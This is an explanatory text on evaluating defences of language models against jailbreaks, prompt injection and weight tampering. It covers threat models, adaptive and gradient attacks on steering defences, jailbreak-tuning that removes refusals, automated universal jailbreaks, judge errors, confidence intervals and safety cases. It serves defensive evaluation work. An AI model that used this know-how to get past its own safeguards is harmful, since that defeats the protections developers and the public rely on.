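Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim that doesn't specify the attacker is often either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with unlimited powers can break anything. Stating the attacker's limits also constrains critics, because an attack that exceeds those limits does not refute the claim, though it may be useful research. For example, the attack that steered AdaSteer's activations would not refute a claim about attackers who can only send text.

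CounterSteer's threat model is a good example. Russinovich lets the attacker control whatever the agent's tools return, but not the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions or the text-generation settings. The attacker may know everything else about the defence, including the examples used to fit it.

Limits on an attacker's effort are harder to justify. As Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Evaluators should therefore plot attack success against steps, queries or hours of work, and check that doubling the effort no longer increases attack success.

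A claim that a mitigation works should describe the setting in which it was tested as well as the attacker. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven open models and then changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The new instructions described personality traits and had nothing to do with safety. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. A new prompt could also make an attack less successful, and another attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%.

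Park and colleagues also found that the activation's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed, and that this position varied with the system prompt. A steering strength chosen under one system prompt may therefore be too weak under another. Developers should test a fix with the system prompts that customers are likely to use and report the worst result.

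A varied set of attacks is more informative than a large set of similar ones. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types, such as searches guided by the model's output scores, rewriting by another language model, and conversations that approach the forbidden subject gradually. Most attacks published since 2023 fall into three of the seven, so an evaluator who picks well-known attacks could easily miss the other four.

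The survey also compared 13 attacks, five defences and four judges on 14 measures, and its conclusions often differed from those the attack success rate alone would suggest. For example, an attack with a high success rate may not work reliably when repeated, and two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses. The survey's threat model excludes attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the start of its reply, so a defence that does well on these measures could still fail against them.

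A claim that a mitigation works should come with the code, the exact weights and a single command that runs the whole defence, so that outside attackers can skip most of the work of rebuilding it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer re-implementing the defences from the 2018 conference than attacking them. Outside attackers are also scarce: in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating published defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

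### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack was capable of succeeding. Let $S(A)$ be the success rate of the best possible attacker who is limited to the set of attacks $A$. If a second attacker can do everything the first can and more, then

$$A \subseteq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(A) \le S(B),$$

because the second attacker can always copy the first. More access therefore can't lower the best possible success rate. If a measured rate does fall when the attacker gains access, the search with more access has missed attacks that exist.

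CounterSteer's results come close to failing this check. Gradient attacks with the exact vector succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes (4%), while a weaker attack, a search that saw only the agent's outputs, succeeded on 3 of 18 examples (17%). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the search had 24 attempts at each example. A fair check would run both attacks on the same examples, with the same number of attempts, and look for examples that only the weaker attack broke.

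An unbounded attack is another way to check the evaluation. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so the attack should succeed every time. Schwinn and Geisler applied this reasoning to circuit breakers. For prompt injection, an evaluator could let the attacker rewrite the user's request as well as the web page. If the agent still does not do what the attacker wants, something is wrong with the attack or the scoring.

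Carlini and colleagues also recommend weakening the defence as a test. With a steering edit, the evaluator can reduce the strength to zero in stages and check that the attack's success rate recovers. If the attack fails even at zero, its failure at full strength is no evidence that the edit works. A newly designed attack should also succeed against an older defence that other attacks have already broken.

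### Attackers who can change the weights

To test a safeguard against an attacker who has the weights, the evaluator has to choose an optimiser, a learning rate, a batch size and a set of training examples, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, recovery times depended heavily on the learning rate and on how the weights were scaled. A claim about tamper resistance should therefore give the fastest recovery found across several optimisers, learning rates and equivalent versions of the weights.

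Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test, because published results were hard to compare. They reviewed four defences and found that none of three common safety tests had been used for more than one of them. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences such as circuit breakers and TAR. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful examples, and altering internal representations.

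Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacked models comply with every request but may be too damaged to give useful help. A separate model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The most harmful attack scored above 0.74 on all 21 models, including the five with defences.

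Taking the highest of 40 noisy scores exaggerates the harm slightly, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples combined with jailbreak techniques. A developer who tests only ordinary harmful fine-tuning will therefore tend to underestimate the risk. These experiments measured whether models still refuse, so they are less informative about unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge itself.

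Attacks on weights and activations can also help test hosted models, even though users never see the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared such attacks with ordinary prompt attacks on models that had undergone unlearning or safety training. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Resistance to the attacks varied along only a few underlying dimensions, so results from a few attacks helped predict the rest.

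An evaluator with access to the weights can therefore get some warning of prompt attacks that nobody has written yet. But the correlation comes from existing models and defences, and it might not hold for a new kind of fix.

### Judges and comparisons

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. The paper likens the usual mistake to judging a new medicine by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

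Comparisons between jailbreaks often go wrong because they count attempts differently for each attack. A paper that reports the best of 50 attempts for a new attack and a single attempt for an old one has not shown that the new attack is better.

Making many attempts also gives an automated judge more chances to make a mistake, because evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful came last after the correction. To see how the order can change, suppose an attack has a reported success rate of 90%, but only half its flagged replies are harmful. Its corrected rate is 45%, which is lower than the 54% for an attack with a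 reported rate of 60% and a precision of 90%.

The suggested remedy for the judge's false positives is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, a single flagged reply has a 50% chance of being harmful, and five have a 97% chance of including at least one harmful reply. But judges often repeat the same mistake, so people still need to read a sample of the flagged replies.

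A judge can also miss harmful replies, which makes a defence look better than it is. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists other known faults, such as favouring long answers and the judge model's own writing. A fix that changes how a model writes could change how often a judge makes each kind of error, so evaluators should measure both error rates on replies from the defended system. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, presents a statistical method for assessing a judge and answering a study's main question at the same time.

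Some tests don't need a model as judge. Russinovich used a fixed program to decide whether each attack on CounterSteer had succeeded, which was possible because the program could inspect the agent's actions. Russinovich needed a model judge only for the quality of the agent's ordinary work, and did not tell it which version had produced each answer.

Under his limit on inaction, the defended model must not fail to act more often than the undefended model does when nobody is attacking it. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs rejected at every threshold. Otherwise, developers can choose the threshold that makes the defence look best.

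### What small counts can show

A measured rate from a small test can be far from the true one. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If attacks succeed in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 2 successes in 52 attempts, $\hat p$ is 0.0385. The top of the fraction is 0.0754 ± 0.0640 and the bottom is 1.074, so the interval runs from 1.1% to 13.0%. The simpler textbook formula gives −1.4% to 9.1%, which includes impossible negative rates and makes the defence look safer than the data justify. These are the intervals for several of the CounterSteer results:

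| Test | Successes | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with a rebuilt vector | 0 of 12 | 0% to 24% |
| Gradient attack with the exact vector | 2 of 52 | 1% to 13% |
| Search over wordings, tool hijacking | 3 of 18 | 6% to 39% |
| Search over wordings, parameter manipulation | 13 of 18 | 49% to 88% |

If the true success rate of an attack is $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so if no attempt succeeds, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A developer needs about 300 attempts without a success to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

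Replaying contest attacks on CounterSteer produced no successes in 2,052 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the attack success rate. But this bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Only 128 of the contest attacks worked on the undefended model, so the bound for attacks that work without the defence is 2.3%. If many of those 128 are variants of the same few ideas, they are not independent, and the bound should be higher.

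The calculation gives no bound for an attack designed after the test. AutoDojo succeeded 17.5% of the time against the same defended model. This doesn't contradict the 0.15%, because AutoDojo's texts did not come from the contest.

### What a certificate should state

A certified claim needs to include the attacks it covers, the assumptions behind the proof, and who or what decides whether an output is harmful. It should also include accuracy or usefulness measured at the same setting as the guarantee. Otherwise, a developer could quote the guarantee from a strict setting and the performance from a loose one.

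Certificates have a sampling problem too. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness usually cover a specific set of examples. A proof that no small change to certain pictures can fool a classifier does not extend to other pictures. Erase-and-check has a similar limitation, since a developer can only estimate from a sample how many harmful requests its filter recognises.

An audit should first compare the theorem with its proof, which would have caught the mistake in Certified Semantic Smoothing. The auditors should then confirm that the software does what the proof assumes, and attack the finished system with methods inside the certified set. If the guarantee is absolute, one successful attack is enough to show that the proof, the software or an assumption is wrong. If it allows some failures, the auditors must find more than it allows to show this. They should also try attacks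 outside the set to measure how much protection remains when the guarantee does not apply.

### What official bodies ask for

AISI set out a five-step process for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the others effective over time.
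3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and have third parties either produce it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Write a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements, share it with outsiders for criticism, and consider publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The process covers things that academic checklists tend to leave out, such as account controls and what happens after release. It is also more permissive about evidence, accepting results on existing collections of attacks as one type, whereas Carlini and colleagues think that attacks not adapted to the defence have very little value. The five steps do not set a pass mark.

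*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published their own policies. All the policies METR examined in 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. A company can use these thresholds to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

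### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer can justify releasing a model even though some people will get past its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper covers a hosted assistant that could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

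Experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time. Testers whose accounts the system would have banned can continue, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account to their total. These results go into a model of how long novices are willing to work and how likely they are to succeed in that time.

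As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices a year each spend six months on an attempt. The expected number of successes is one a year without the assistant and four with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes two months, the novices have four months left for the rest of the work, and the expected number falls to two. Releasing the protected assistant therefore adds one expected success a year, and the developer compares the resulting harm with a threshold set in advance.

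This argument depends on the testers being at least as capable and well motivated as real novices, and on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in use. It also assumes that each attacker has to put in the effort of breaking the safeguards separately, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks, including from black markets, and update the safeguards every 24 hours. The developer also has to estimate how much harm could occur if the safeguards suddenly failed and took a month to repair.

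Nasr and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They accept that a defense can be secure on computational grounds only if an attack would need more computation than current technology can deliver, as with good encryption.

CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI found a way past every system it tested, but that its testers were taking longer to find universal jailbreaks, which they had once found in minutes. Then in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation weakens an argument based on how many hours human testers need, because computing time is cheaper than expert labour and easier to buy in bulk.

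The argument that a mitigation helps by making attacks more expensive is strongest for a hosted model whose likely attackers have few resources, because the developer can watch for new attacks, repair the safeguards and restrict access. It is weaker for prompt injection, because a criminal can use one good attack on thousands of victims. An attack that costs $10,000 to develop and earns $50 per victim breaks even after 200 victims.

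When a model's weights can be downloaded, developers have to rely on the argument that attacks are too difficult or expensive, but this is also where that argument is weakest. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it onerous. Developers also can't recall or repair downloaded copies. Whatever deters attackers at release must keep deterring them as computing gets cheaper and attack tools improve.

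### Three ways to word a claim

A tested claim should name the attacks and give the counts. For CounterSteer, it could read:

> On gpt-oss-20b, an attacker who knew the exact steering vector and controlled only tool output succeeded with gradient attacks in 2 of 52 episodes (95% interval 1% to 13%). An automated attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% without the defence. The agent kept 94.4% of its performance on harmless AgentDojo tasks. The developer ran all these tests, and other attacks may succeed more often.

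A cost-raising claim should say whom the cost is meant to deter and when the claim stops applying. This one uses invented figures:

> Twenty paid testers needed a median of 40 hours to get the assistant to answer a hazardous request. The developer estimates that this keeps the added risk from novices working alone below the stated threshold. The estimate does not cover organised groups, and it no longer holds if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. If that happens, the developer will repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

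A certified claim should keep what someone has proved apart from what someone has measured. For erase-and-check with Llama 2 as the filter, it could read:

> If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the system is provably at least as likely to reject the result as the filter is to flag the original request. In tests, the filter flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests (95% interval 89% to 94%), and the system accepted 97% of harmless prompts. The guarantee does not cover rewording, text added elsewhere, or harmful requests that the filter misses.
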